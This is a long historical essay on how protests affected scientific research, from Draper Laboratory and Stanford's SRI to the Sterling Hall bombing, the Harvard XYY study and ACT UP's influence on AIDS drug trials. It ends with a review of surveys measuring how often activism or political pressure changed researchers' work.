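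Draper Laboratory kept working on missiles after it separated from MIT. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), describes how a committee held up its proposal to design the guidance system for a new missile, Trident I, because the work might break MIT's new policy. The Navy gave the laboratory the job in 1971, while MIT still owned it. The separation took effect in 1973, and all the existing government contracts moved to the new nonprofit company that July. Trident I went into service in 1979 with Draper guidance, and the laboratory also worked on the Air Force's MX missile.

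### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford had a similar problem with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation it had founded in 1946. Students objected to SRI's work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Southeast Asia, and to classified research on the campus itself, mostly in electronics.

The campus research is a good test of protest's effect because the faculty considered the same question twice. In 1967, a faculty committee spent a year on classified research and largely endorsed it. From 9 April 1969, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and used its print shop to publish what they had learned about its contracts. On 24 April, the academic senate adopted rules that effectively banned classified research. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that the head of the electronics laboratories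 described the mood as "near hysteria". The war had also become less popular between the two decisions, but the occupation probably explains why the senate acted that month.

The ban covered about $2 million of contracts, and Stanford held $16.4 million in military contracts that year, so most of its military research was unclassified and could stay. When one of the affected laboratories closed, 25 of its staff went to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them. Six others started their own businesses.

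The future of SRI was harder to settle. A protest document in *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, posted by Altenberg, called for Stanford and SRI to become a centre of research for peaceful purposes. Most members of a study committee preferred to sell SRI but ban it from chemical weapons and counterinsurgency research. In May 1969 the trustees chose to give up SRI without restrictions. They argued that restrictions would cripple it, and a poll of SRI's employees had found little support for any. SRI was to buy its independence by paying Stanford 1% of its revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million.

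### Did the research shrink?

| | Before separation | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Draper, staff | More than 2,000 at the peak of Apollo | Just over 2,000 in 1988; 1,104 in 1995; more than 2,300 in 2023 |
| Draper, money | About $54 million a year in 1969, half of it from the Pentagon | $116 million a year for nuclear weapons work alone in 1983; more than $850 million in total in 2023 |
| SRI, staff | 1,500 professionals in 1968 | 2,600 specialists in the early 1970s |
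| SRI, money | $64 million in 1968; $58 million in 1969 | $70 million a year in the early 1970s |

Military research at Draper grew. In 1969, the Pentagon paid $27 million for all its work there, or about $73 million in 1983 prices. By 1983, Draper was earning well over that from nuclear weapons work alone (Tucker, *Just a Little Nervous*). Its one large fall in staff came after 1988, when the Cold War was ending and the Navy had almost finished developing its next missile, Trident II. Morgan and colleagues estimate that Draper lost almost half its workforce, a far larger loss than any protest caused. Draper has since recovered (Draper, 2023).

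There may have been a dip around the time the laboratory separated from MIT, but protest would not be the obvious cause. Half the laboratory's staff had been working for NASA, and Apollo was ending. MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972) says that a downturn in the laboratory's field was slowing the separation.

SRI stayed roughly the same size. After inflation, its revenue in the early 1970s was a little lower than in 1968 and a little higher than in 1969. (The staff figures may not cover the same people.) Time's *The Magician And the Think Tank* describes SRI as still doing highly classified military research, and lists counterinsurgency and chemical warfare among the subjects it had worked on.

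The location and oversight of the research therefore changed at both universities, but its topics barely did. Even Draper's move was small. Its new headquarters was close to MIT, and 725 MIT graduate students completed degrees as Draper Fellows in the first 25 years. Opponents then tried to force the laboratory out of Cambridge through a November 1983 referendum to ban nuclear weapons research in the city. Cambridge had regulated gene splicing six years earlier, but its voters rejected this ban by 60% to 40%, after a well-funded campaign by Draper and its supporters.

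The separations gave protesters some of what they wanted. Universities no longer lent their names to missile design, and students who wanted no part in it could avoid it more easily. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) concludes that the upheaval changed some universities' contracting policies "with ambiguous results". Around the same time, Congress also pushed military money off campus. The Mansfield Amendment limited the Pentagon to research with a direct and apparent military purpose, according to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*. That law would have ended military funding for some basic science even without the laboratory occupations.

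### The bombing in Madison

The Army Mathematics Research Center occupied upper floors of Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Antiwar activists had campaigned for years to remove the center. Early on 24 August 1970, four young men set off a bomb beside the building, at an hour they had picked because they expected it to be empty.

The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist working in a basement laboratory, and injured four other people, one of them a patient in the hospital across the street. UW–Madison's *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing* (2020) notes that Fassnacht's research had no connection with the Army centre.

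The damage also fell mostly on people who were not the target. The bomb severely damaged the physics department but "barely affected" the centre, according to Physics Today's *FBI renew hunt for University of Wisconsin bombing suspect* (2010). Recordings in UW–Madison Libraries' *Sterling Hall Bombing of 1970 Oral History Project* include one about a student's destroyed thesis and another about the effect on nuclear physics research. Several buildings were damaged, at an estimated cost of between about $2 million and more than $2.7 million. The centre later moved elsewhere in Madison and kept its Army funding into the 1980s.

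The bombing probably made protest in Madison decline faster and more sharply than it otherwise would have. Activists had reason to recoil from the killing. The Wisconsin Historical Society says that it brought "a sudden halt to the violence" on both sides, and the university's libraries call it a turning point. But protest was also fading on other campuses while American troops were leaving Vietnam. Johnson reported that MIT no longer faced a constant threat of confrontation in 1970–71, and Leslie describes Stanford's demonstrations dwindling after the invasion of Laos in early 1971.

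### Harvard's XYY study

Most boys have one X and one Y chromosome, but about one in a thousand has an extra Y. In 1965 researchers in Scotland reported that men with an extra Y were unusually common in a high-security hospital. Newspapers later wrongly claimed that an American mass murderer had the extra chromosome, and many people came to believe in a "criminal chromosome".

The Scottish researchers had studied men who were already locked up, so they could not tell how most boys with an extra Y turn out. Stanley Walzer, a child psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and the geneticist Park Gerald tested newborn boys at a Boston hospital, told parents about any extra X or Y, and followed those boys as they grew up. A federal centre for studies of crime and delinquency funded part of the study.

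Science for the People, a national network of radical scientists that had grown out of the antiwar movement, set out to stop the study. Its main spokesmen were Jon Beckwith, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, and Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who later testified about gene splicing in Cambridge. They complained to the medical school in 1974 and published their case in *New Scientist* that November.

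Their central objection was that the study could harm the boys it identified. A parent who has heard of the "criminal chromosome" may treat an ordinary tantrum as a warning sign, and the child may respond by behaving worse. Researchers then couldn't tell whether the chromosome or the parents' expectations had caused any trouble the boys got into. Beckwith and King added that no treatment existed for an extra Y, and that the researchers had not told parents enough for them to give proper consent.

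Walzer replied that some of these boys would have trouble with speech or reading, and that he could help their families deal with it early. He also thought it wrong to find something unusual in a child and hide it from the parents. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of cruelty, but it didn't answer the charge of bad science. Keeping the result from parents would have given cleaner data, but it would have meant giving up the honesty Walzer was defending. The two sides were partly arguing over whether anyone should collect the information at all.

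A Harvard committee on medical research supported the study in December 1974, and the medical faculty voted 199 to 35 in March 1975 to let it continue. Walzer stopped recruiting that spring anyway. He said the dispute had exhausted him and described hostile phone calls and threats to his family. He could also expect the argument to continue, because other organisations were joining the opposition, including the Children's Defense Fund.

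Outside pressure on Walzer ended the recruitment after arguments inside the university had failed to. The outside groups might never have heard of the study if Beckwith and King had not published their objections. But Beckwith and King worked through committees and articles, and a scientist can take part in that kind of debate without fearing for his children. Both Walzer and Dario Ringach, the neuroscientist who gave up monkey research in 2006, stopped even though they had their institutions' permission to continue.

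Walzer kept following the boys he had already found. Recruitment would have ended eventually anyway, as it already had in similar projects in New Haven, Toronto and Winnipeg, so Harvard probably lost a few years of new recruits to the protest. Researchers in Edinburgh went on testing newborns until 1979, and a Danish group started again in 1980.

The results partly supported both sides. A 1976 study of tall men in Copenhagen found that 5 of the 12 with an extra Y chromosome had criminal convictions, a higher share than among other men, but no sign that they were especially violent. Projects that followed boys with an extra Y from birth found that most led ordinary lives, though more of them than usual needed help with language and reading. Beckwith and King were right to call the criminal chromosome a myth, but some of the best evidence against it came from studies much like the one they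 had opposed.

### What scientists could do that other protesters could not

Moore argues that scientists who joined the protests had access that outsiders lacked. Members of Science for the People interrupted scientific meetings they were entitled to attend, and some turned down professional awards or used the ceremonies to denounce military research. They made public the kind of disagreement that experts had usually kept private. This helped end scientists' unchallenged authority, but Moore adds that scientific evidence became more important in politics.

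The XYY dispute fits this account well. Anyone could have called the study cruel, but it took a geneticist to argue convincingly that it couldn't answer its research question, and only a member of the medical faculty could make his colleagues debate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists had a similar advantage when it questioned the emergency cooling of nuclear reactors, because in both cases the scientists could read the technical documents and find a specific fault.

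Expertise was less useful against weapons research. The Navy knew what Draper's guidance systems were for and wanted them anyway, so exposing the details did not embarrass it into stopping. Scientists could still refuse to do the work, as the Society for Social Responsibility in Science, founded by pacifists in 1949, had urged. But Moore describes the Society as never becoming more than a forum for discussion. The one-day research stoppage in 1969 did not threaten an employer that could find other engineers.

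Unlike students, scientists who spoke out also risked losing their role in advising the government. Some of Richard Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed his plans for a missile defence system and a supersonic airliner. Bridger recounts that Nixon then dismantled the advisory system, and that later administrations relied more on people from industry and the military, who were less inclined to object.

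## How did AIDS activists change drug trials?

Unlike Jon Beckwith, the geneticist who criticized Harvard's XYY study, most of the AIDS activists who challenged American drug trials in the late 1980s had no scientific training, so they taught themselves. They also differed from most protesters at laboratories, test fields and reactors in wanting more research, and wanting it sooner. Between 1989 and 1992 they helped get unapproved drugs to patients outside trials, pushed officials to approve drugs on less evidence, and won seats on the committees that planned government trials. But one of the drugs they fought for turned out to add little to the treatment patients already had.

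### How a drug trial works

American drug testing usually had three phases. In Phase I, researchers gave a new drug to a few people to look for side effects and find a usable dose. Phase II tested whether the drug worked, and Phase III tested it again in a larger group. In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein puts the usual time to approval at six to eight years, which was longer than many people with AIDS expected to live.

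To find out whether a drug works, researchers need to compare patients who take it with a control group, which gets either a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older treatment. They assign patients to groups at random, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. A trial of this kind that ended in 1989 tested AZT, the first drug approved to treat HIV, in people who had the virus but no symptoms. In about a year, 33 people on the placebo developed AIDS, compared with 11 in a similar-sized group on a moderate dose of AZT.

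Researchers also decide who may join a trial. A drug's effects are easier to see if everyone in the trial has similar blood test results and takes no other medicines, but strict rules can leave few people eligible. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three eligible.

Finally, researchers have to choose how to measure whether a drug works. Deaths and serious illnesses are the surest evidence, but it can take years for enough of them to happen. A surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the patient's health, gives quicker results. For HIV the obvious marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus depletes. But a drug can improve the marker without helping the patient. By 1991 doctors knew that some drugs for irregular heartbeat improved the usual markers but tripled the risk of death from sudden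 cardiac arrest.

In an early AZT trial, some AIDS patients pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted them to find out which they had been given, since AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. When people in both groups take the drug, the groups' results differ less, and researchers need longer to find out whether it works.

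### Protests at the FDA and NIH

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, started in New York in early 1987 and soon had chapters in other cities. It held its first national protest on 11 October 1988 at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500. Some protesters lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested 200 people.

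The protesters demanded access to any drug that had passed Phase I and looked effective in theory. They wanted placebo trials to end, trial participants to be free to take medicines that prevent other infections, and insurers to pay for experimental drugs. They also wanted trials to admit everyone the epidemic affected, including women, people of colour, poor people and people who injected drugs, as Gotham Center's *The majority of people dying of AIDS were people of color* describes. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes ACT UP as saying it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy". That doesn't quite fit the first demand, since Phase I doesn't test whether a drug works.

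By 1990 activists had come to think that a shortage of good drugs was a bigger obstacle than the FDA. On 21 May, about 1,000 people protested at NIH in Bethesda, and some occupied the office of the official who ran its AIDS trials. Police arrested 82. The Zinn Education Project's *ACT UP National Action to Storm the NIH* lists their official demands, including tests of all potential treatments, a lower price for AZT, and more women and people of colour in trials. They also wanted more research on opportunistic infections, the illnesses that take hold once HIV has weakened the immune system. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Storm the NIH* adds a demand for activists to join the committees that oversaw AIDS research.

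Officials and researchers had already begun to move on most of these points. The dates come mainly from Epstein.

| Demand | Before the protest | After the protest |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs outside trials (1988) | March 1987: FDA announces wider access for terminally ill patients. July 1988: it allows small personal imports | June 1989: NIH's head of AIDS research backs parallel track |
| Faster approval (1988) | Conservatives have pressed for it for years | 1991: FDA approves ddI. 1992: it approves ddC under new rules for accelerated approval |
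| Broader eligibility (1988 and 1990) | Common in cancer trials | October 1990: leading statisticians call for it |
| Research on opportunistic infections (1990) | 1987: community trials begin. 1989: FDA approves a preventive drug on their results | Unclear how far NIH shifted its spending |
| Seats on NIH committees (1990) | 1989: NIH's head of AIDS research favours them, but researchers object | Activists get 22 seats |

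The import rule was partly a response to earlier pressure. The FDA's commissioner announced it at a Boston conference where ACT UP demonstrators filled the first three rows.

### Drugs for people outside the trials

Officials feared that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug without one. In 1988 Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, told a meeting of infectious disease specialists that wider access would improve trials. He said patients who joined only to get the drug were ruining the data by cheating, bribing their way in and dropping out. If they could get it elsewhere, he argued, the remaining volunteers would be more likely to follow the rules.

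Jim Eigo and other New York activists proposed a system called parallel track. While a drug was in Phase II, it would be given free to patients who couldn't join the trial, for example because they didn't qualify or lived too far away. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for AIDS trials, endorsed the idea in June 1989. He said it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to make people join trials.

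The policy was narrower than many activists had wanted. According to *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency*, patients who qualified for a trial could not simply choose parallel track instead, and doctors had to be able to monitor parallel track patients for side effects. Even so, more than 3,000 people with AIDS received ddC free from its manufacturer before the drug was approved.

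### Patients and doctors run their own trials

The clearest progress on opportunistic infections came from local doctors and their patients. Pneumocystis pneumonia was a common cause of death in people with AIDS, and an inhaled drug called pentamidine seemed able to prevent it. NIH's researchers rated a trial as a high priority in February 1987 but did not start recruiting until June 1988. Meanwhile, activists asked Fauci to recommend the drug, and he refused because no data showed that it worked.

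Community groups in New York and San Francisco ran trials that research institutions had left undone, testing whether pentamidine could prevent AIDS-related pneumonia. The San Francisco trial compared different doses and gave nobody a placebo. In 1989 the FDA approved pentamidine for this use, the first time it had approved a drug solely on data from community trials. These activists supplied data that officials said they lacked, whereas some opponents of GM crops wrecked publicly funded safety studies.

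### How activists learned to argue with scientists

Mark Harrington, who became one of ACT UP's leading experts on drug trials, was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Douglas Richman, a virologist who worked on the NIH trials, recalled that he would have punished a medical student for giving a lecture as inaccurate as Harrington's first talk to the researchers. But Richman came to regard Harrington as "a very sophisticated important contributor".

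Activists got into the discussion by learning the scientific vocabulary. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes other ways they gained credibility. They presented themselves as speaking for the patients researchers needed to recruit. They also made arguments that were both moral and scientific. For example, they argued that keeping women out of a trial was unfair and left doctors unsure how the drug would affect women.

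Activists also took sides in existing disputes among experts. Some statisticians thought trials should admit a wide range of patients, since doctors would later prescribe the drug to a wide range of patients. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for NIH's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in 1989, found much of it sensible, and then invited activists to join her working group.

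Activists knew things about patients' lives that researchers could miss. One man believed AZT was holding off his dementia, but he was told he would have to stop taking it to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight. Rebecca Smith, an ACT UP member, encouraged him to ask whether there was any medical reason not to take both. He ended up in a new study that alternated the two treatments.

### Did they need the demonstrations?

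*Virtual diversity* argues that activists would not have changed established practice without enough expertise to propose workable trials, though protest may have made scientists take the activists seriously. It presents this as a disagreement with Epstein, but Epstein too wrote that activists did not gain influence "simply by applying political muscle".

The committee seats are a good test of the protest's effect, because Fauci was willing to grant them before activists protested at NIH. In 1989, he told his staff to get researchers used to the idea, but the researchers resisted. Late that year, activists came uninvited to a meeting, and NIH offered them a separate advisory group. They kept insisting on seats on the existing committees. After the May 1990 protest, Fauci overruled the researchers and opened all the meetings. Anderson's *Demonstrating Discontent, May 21, 1990* quotes Peter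 Staley, a New York activist, who says the protest showed officials how important the goal was. Staley has an interest in giving the protest credit, but the timing supports him. The protest gave Fauci a reason to stop waiting for the researchers to agree, though it probably didn't change his mind.

Activists were careful to stay on speaking terms with the people they denounced. Harrington recalled that before the NIH protest, Staley suggested having dinner with Fauci to warn him about it. At a meeting with the FDA two weeks after the 1988 protest, a small group of activists focused on a few priorities instead of going through all their demands.

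### The movement splits

Only a few people could do this technical work, and most of them were well-educated white men. Epstein uses another scholar's terms to distinguish the "lay expert" activists from the "lay lay" activists, who had less and less say. Women in ACT UP's New York chapter had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with government officials about women with HIV. They were furious to find Harrington's committee on its way to a social event with the same officials, and some proposed that nobody in ACT UP meet with the government for six months. The core of Harrington's committee then left to form the Treatment Action Group. The San Francisco chapter split too, between members who wanted to concentrate on drugs and those who also wanted to fight inequality in health care.

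One dispute was about a trial testing whether AZT could stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Members of the New York women's caucus called it unethical, partly because it seemed to put fetuses ahead of women. Several black women who helped to run the trial denounced the protesters. In the results announced in 1994, more than a quarter of the babies whose mothers took a placebo were infected, compared with 8% of those whose mothers took AZT. If the protesters had stopped the trial, they would have delayed one of the most useful findings about AZT. But the protesters were right that researchers had neglected women's own treatment. Until 1986, trials had routinely excluded women who might become pregnant.

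### Did the faster approvals help patients?

In February 1991 the FDA's advisers agreed to accept CD4 counts as evidence for drugs of the same type as AZT. That July they recommended ddI by five votes to two, before its main trial had finished. The completed trial later confirmed that ddI helped patients.

Relying on CD4 counts worked less well with ddC. In April 1992 the advisers voted eight to three to approve it for use with AZT, mainly because small studies had shown the combination raised CD4 counts. In a larger trial, reported in 1993, 42% of patients on AZT alone became seriously ill or died, compared with 43% on ddC alone and 39% on both. Those differences could have been due to chance, even though patients on both drugs had again gained more CD4 cells.

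A European trial called Concorde raised similar doubts about CD4 counts as a marker. It compared 877 people who started AZT before they had symptoms with 872 who were meant to wait. The early starters had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 93% of the others. The comparison was imperfect because 282 people in the second group switched to AZT early. Still, patients benefited less than one would expect from the rise in their CD4 counts.

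Early access also threatened the trials. By late 1991, as many as 10,000 Americans may have been taking ddC made by underground laboratories without the manufacturer's permission. People who could buy ddC nearby had little reason to stay in a trial where they might not get it. Thomas Chalmers, a trials expert at Harvard, called the clubs that sold such drugs "the most serious step backward" he had seen in a long time. *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, by a patient advocate, gives a similar warning from breast cancer, where doctors adopted an unproven treatment too early. But the fears about ddI proved exaggerated, since its trial was completed even after the FDA approved the drug.

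Some activists changed their minds about accelerated approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group argued that it encouraged companies to produce more drugs like AZT, and that some companies were avoiding the follow-up studies they were required to do. Project Inform and many other groups defended the policy, and the FDA kept it. Researchers were by then turning to a better marker, the amount of virus in the blood. In 1995 and 1996 the FDA used accelerated approval for some of the first protease inhibitors, a new type of HIV drug that sharply reduced deaths from AIDS when combined with older drugs.

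### Who else wanted faster approval?

*Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits activists with changes that sped up drug approval by at least two years. They deserve only part of that credit, because they had powerful allies. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had long wanted lighter regulation of drug companies. Vice President Dan Quayle's council on competitiveness supported approving drugs on early evidence, which also let companies start selling them sooner.

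Some of the new rules came too early to have been caused by the big protests. The FDA announced its 1987 access plan when ACT UP was just forming. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* also lists a 1988 fast-track scheme. The FDA issued it in the same month as the Rockville protest, so officials must have started work on it before the protest.

Fauci has given activists much of the credit for changing his views. In the 2024 interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he says that the old, rigid approach to trials suited other diseases but not HIV, "and the activists knew it". He had already told the *Washington Post* in 1989 that much of their criticism was "absolutely valid".

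Britain, which had a smaller epidemic and quieter activists, offers a rough comparison. Its government refused to license ddI on the basis of surrogate markers, and the Concorde researchers kept their placebo group after the Americans had stopped a similar trial in 1989. Martin Hirsch, who helped oversee the American trials, said he and his colleagues would have been "strung up" if they had carried on. But American researchers thought the British were more sceptical of new treatments in general, so activism may not explain the whole difference.

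The activists' influence is clearest in getting patients onto research committees and opening trials to more women and people who injected drugs. Conservatives and drug companies had much less reason to push for these changes, though they might still have won faster drug approval without ACT UP.

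## How many researchers say protest changed their work?

AIDS activists ended up on committees with scientists they had protested against, while Dario Ringach and Stanley Walzer cut their research short. These outcomes may not be typical, because people mostly write about protests when something dramatic has happened. Surveys give a better idea of how often protest changes research. In the most direct poll, about 3% of biologists said activists had influenced their work. That figure is unreliable because about 95% of the people invited didn't respond, and the effect may be much larger in a few specialties.

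### What genetic engineers thought of public attention

Between 1988 and 1995, the biologist Isaac Rabino ran three surveys of scientists who worked with recombinant DNA. He summarised the results in *The Biotech Future* (American Scientist, 1998). Of 430 American scientists surveyed in 1988–89, soon after the first outdoor tests of engineered bacteria, almost a quarter thought public attention did more harm than good, and almost twice as many thought it did more good than harm. By 1995, more than half of 1,257 American scientists thought it benefited their field, and fewer than a fifth thought it did more harm than good.

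Rabino also reported that 34% of the first group felt negatively affected, while 61% agreed that litigation called for greater social responsibility. The 34% is higher than the share who saw more harm than good, but the two answers are compatible, since a scientist can lose months to a controversy and still think that attention has helped the field.

We can't tell from these answers how many experiments changed. Public attention includes newspaper stories and political support for funding as well as lawsuits and protests. A scientist who dropped a plan to release bacteria outdoors might still call the attention beneficial because it brought in grants, while another might call it harmful because of a frightening film but have changed nothing. Respondents can also agree that scientists should be more responsible without changing their own work, so the 61% is evidence about attitudes, not about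 what anyone did in the laboratory.

Europeans were gloomier in Rabino's 1992 survey, where a third saw more harm than benefit in public attention and only a quarter saw the reverse. In Germany almost two-thirds saw it as harmful, and 92% worried that controversy and regulation were making their country less competitive, compared with just over a third in Britain. Activists destroyed most of the European field trials after the survey, so those attacks can't explain the German answers. Germany had adopted a strict law on genetic engineering in 1990, and public opposition there was strong. Because the question combined controversy with regulation, we can't tell which bothered German scientists more.

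Money may have influenced American scientists' choice of topic more than protest did. Almost two-thirds of the 1995 respondents had lost government funding, and many academics were turning to companies instead. Rabino cites a separate study by David Blumenthal and colleagues, in which more than a third of scientists with industry funding said they chose topics with commercial uses in mind, compared with 14% of those without it. Blumenthal's team asked about topics directly, so their result is much more useful here than answers to a question about public attention.

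### Nature's poll of 980 biologists

In January 2011 the journal *Nature* emailed about 20,000 biologists to ask about animal research, and 980 took part. Cressey (2011) reported in *Animal research* that activists had affected nearly a quarter of the respondents, including any who knew someone activists had affected negatively.

*Nature* asked these people whether activists had changed their research. It also asked people with ethical concerns about using animals whether those concerns had changed their research.

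| | Number who answered | They or someone they knew affected by activists | Activists influenced their research | Their own concerns influenced their research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with animals | 689 | 169 (25%) | 26 (4%) | 54 (8%) |
| Don't work with animals | 291 | 59 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 84 (29%) |
| Total | 980 | 228 (23%) | 31 (3%) | 138 (14%) |

Twenty-six animal researchers had changed the direction or practice of their work. They were 15% of the 169 animal researchers affected by activists, but under 3% of everyone who answered. Many of the 169 may only have had a colleague who received a threat, so it would be wrong to read the 15% as the share of targeted scientists who gave in.

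The poll probably missed some of the chilling effect, because *Nature* put the question about changed research only to people who said they or someone they knew had been affected. A student who didn't know any of the victims, but decided to work on yeast after reading about the firebombs in Los Angeles, would have answered no to the first question and never seen the second.

More than four times as many respondents had changed their plans because of their own concerns as because of activists. This comparison may understate activists' influence, because the poll roughly separates fear from conscience but doesn't show whether activists had prompted some of the concerns. Someone who saw the Silver Spring photographs as a teenager and later chose not to work with animals might well describe that as a matter of conscience.

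About 58% of respondents agreed that animal rights activists were a real threat to essential biomedical research, but only about 4% said activists had changed their own work. The 58% may have been thinking of colleagues in more exposed fields. Only 38 of the 689 animal researchers worked with primates, while most used mice or rats. The published tables don't show which species were used by the 26 who changed their work. One of them, an American academic who had faced violent protests, was now "much less willing to conduct any studies on non-human primates", in a passage quoted by National Review. If several of the others also worked with primates, the share of primate researchers who changed course would be far above 4%.

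The British answers are consistent with the decline in attacks there after the mid-2000s. Of 66 British respondents, 27 had been affected or knew someone who had, the highest share of any region. But 25 thought activism against researchers had decreased in the past five years, and only 13 thought it had increased. Three said activists had influenced their research, too few to compare with other countries.

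### Keeping quiet about animal research

*Nature* didn't ask whether anyone had changed their research in its earlier poll, from 2006, though that poll is sometimes cited as evidence of the same chilling effect. It drew 1,682 responses in four days. According to *Scientists' attitudes to animal research*, 71% of those who answered the question believed the animal rights movement made it difficult for a researcher to voice a nuanced opinion, such as support for most animal experiments but not all.

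That question's wording also blamed the movement. In 2011 *Nature* asked instead whether "polarized views" made nuance difficult, and 73% agreed. The answer choices were different, so we shouldn't read much into the two-point increase. Still, scientists seem to have found the subject just as awkward when the question didn't mention activists. *Scientists share thoughts on animal research* (Ainsworth, 2006) quotes one neuroscientist who was more worried about the scientific community, which seemed unwilling "to ask itself hard questions".

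In a 2006 survey of 837 animal researchers, only 40 said they had turned down a chance to discuss their work with the public, while 516 said they had never had one. In answer to a separate question, 91 said their institutions discouraged them from talking to the public. Some of the 516 might have found a chance to speak if they had felt safer looking for one, or if their employers had helped.

### Researchers on a list

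Joanna Kempner, a sociologist who also co-wrote *Undone Science*, used a better method to study a different kind of pressure, which came from politics. In July 2003 Republican congressman Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. It failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. NIH reviewed the grants, defended all of them and cancelled none.

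In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the 162 scientists whose grants critics had singled out, then sent all 162 a survey. Of the 82 who completed it, 51% said they now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their proposals. "I do not study sex workers," one wrote, "I study 'women at risk'". Many regarded this as cosmetic, but 24% made larger changes. About 17% had dropped studies or not renewed them, and 7% had redesigned studies to be less controversial, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people and sexual minorities.

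Two people moved to research posts with guaranteed salaries, one went abroad, and one left academic research. About 10% felt proud to be on the list, and some scientists said being on it had made them more determined to finish their work. Even some of these scientists changed their proposals to avoid trouble.

Kempner's 24% is higher than the 15% in *Nature*'s poll, but everyone Kempner contacted had been a target, while *Nature* included people who merely knew one. The threats were different too. Politicians can take away the money a scientist needs, and most of Kempner's respondents still wanted NIH grants because other funders couldn't pay for studies of the size they had in mind. Animal rights activists had no such control over grants, but some threatened people's homes. We therefore can't infer from Kempner's result how scientists respond to a sit-in or a firebomb, but it does show that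 scientists may drop a topic even if they keep their grants and their institutions defend them.

Kempner's higher response rate makes her result more reliable. Even if none of the 80 people who didn't complete her survey had changed anything, about 20 of the 162, or 12%, would still have dropped or redesigned studies. The same calculation for *Nature*'s poll gives 31 of about 20,000, a minimum so close to zero that it tells us almost nothing. Kempner's figures still depend on what people remembered two or three years later, and she warns that they can't prove the controversy caused the changes. Scientists always adjust their proposals to suit funders, so she counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist attributed it to the controversy.

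### Surveys since 2023

Recent surveys cover harassment in more detail, but most still don't count abandoned research. The largest German survey, conducted in late 2023, was sent to 60,000 academics and received 2,621 valid responses. *Tackling hostility towards scientists* (Sokolovska, 2025) reports that 45% of respondents had experienced some form of hostility, most often condescending remarks or doubts about their competence. Only 2–3% reported threats of violence or death. Some of the hostility came from other academics, so the 45% figure does not measure protest.

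In the same survey, 72% agreed that attacks may lead researchers to avoid controversial topics, including people who only "rather" agreed. The question was about researchers in general, so someone who had never changed a topic could agree with it. The result therefore doesn't show a far bigger chilling effect than *Nature* found. When asked about their own conduct, only 21% said that hostility had made them doubt their public statements.

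Averages across all academics also hide large differences between fields. Blümel and Brandt's *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany* found that 10% of sociologists reported attacks serious enough to be legally relevant, such as threats of violence, compared with 2% of the comparison group. Respondents also mentioned climate research, gender studies and vaccination as subjects that attract hostility.

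In the United States, governments appear to have changed more research recently than protesters have. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports a survey of 4,003 researchers in autumn 2025. One in five had avoided certain topics because of state laws or policies, rising to 29% in states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. Only about 3% of the people invited responded, and those angry about the laws may have been more likely to do so. But even if the true overall share were only 10%, it would be about three times the 3% in *Nature*'s poll.

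SciOPS, a survey panel based at Arizona State University, found in 2026 that 55% of academic scientists had edited keywords in research proposals since January 2025. The results came from 280 scientists at 131 universities, according to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* (2026). Kempner's share was similar, at 51%, but she surveyed only people on a list of targets, while SciOPS sampled scientists in several fields whether or not anyone had attacked them. This suggests that the newer pressure has reached far more people. In both cases, though, a scientist who changes a word may still do the same experiment.

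Self-censorship in public is also easier to find than abandoned research. In a German survey on the debate about Israel and Palestine, 76% of respondents reported some restraint, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Researchers censored themselves most at public events and less within their own departments. For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 university communicators in nine countries, who said that scientists rarely withdrew from public debate completely or for good. When a researcher stops giving interviews after a hostile campaign, both the researcher and the public lose something, but the research may continue as before.

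### Who the surveys miss

People who left a field because of protest are the hardest to reach. *Nature* contacted biologists, so it was unlikely to reach anyone who had left biology. Rabino relied on members of the American Society for Microbiology, and a student scared away from gene splicing would have had little reason to join. Kempner found the four people who changed jobs or moved abroad because she started with a list of names from 2003 and later traced them. A survey of people still working in laboratories would have missed at least the two who had left the country or academic research.

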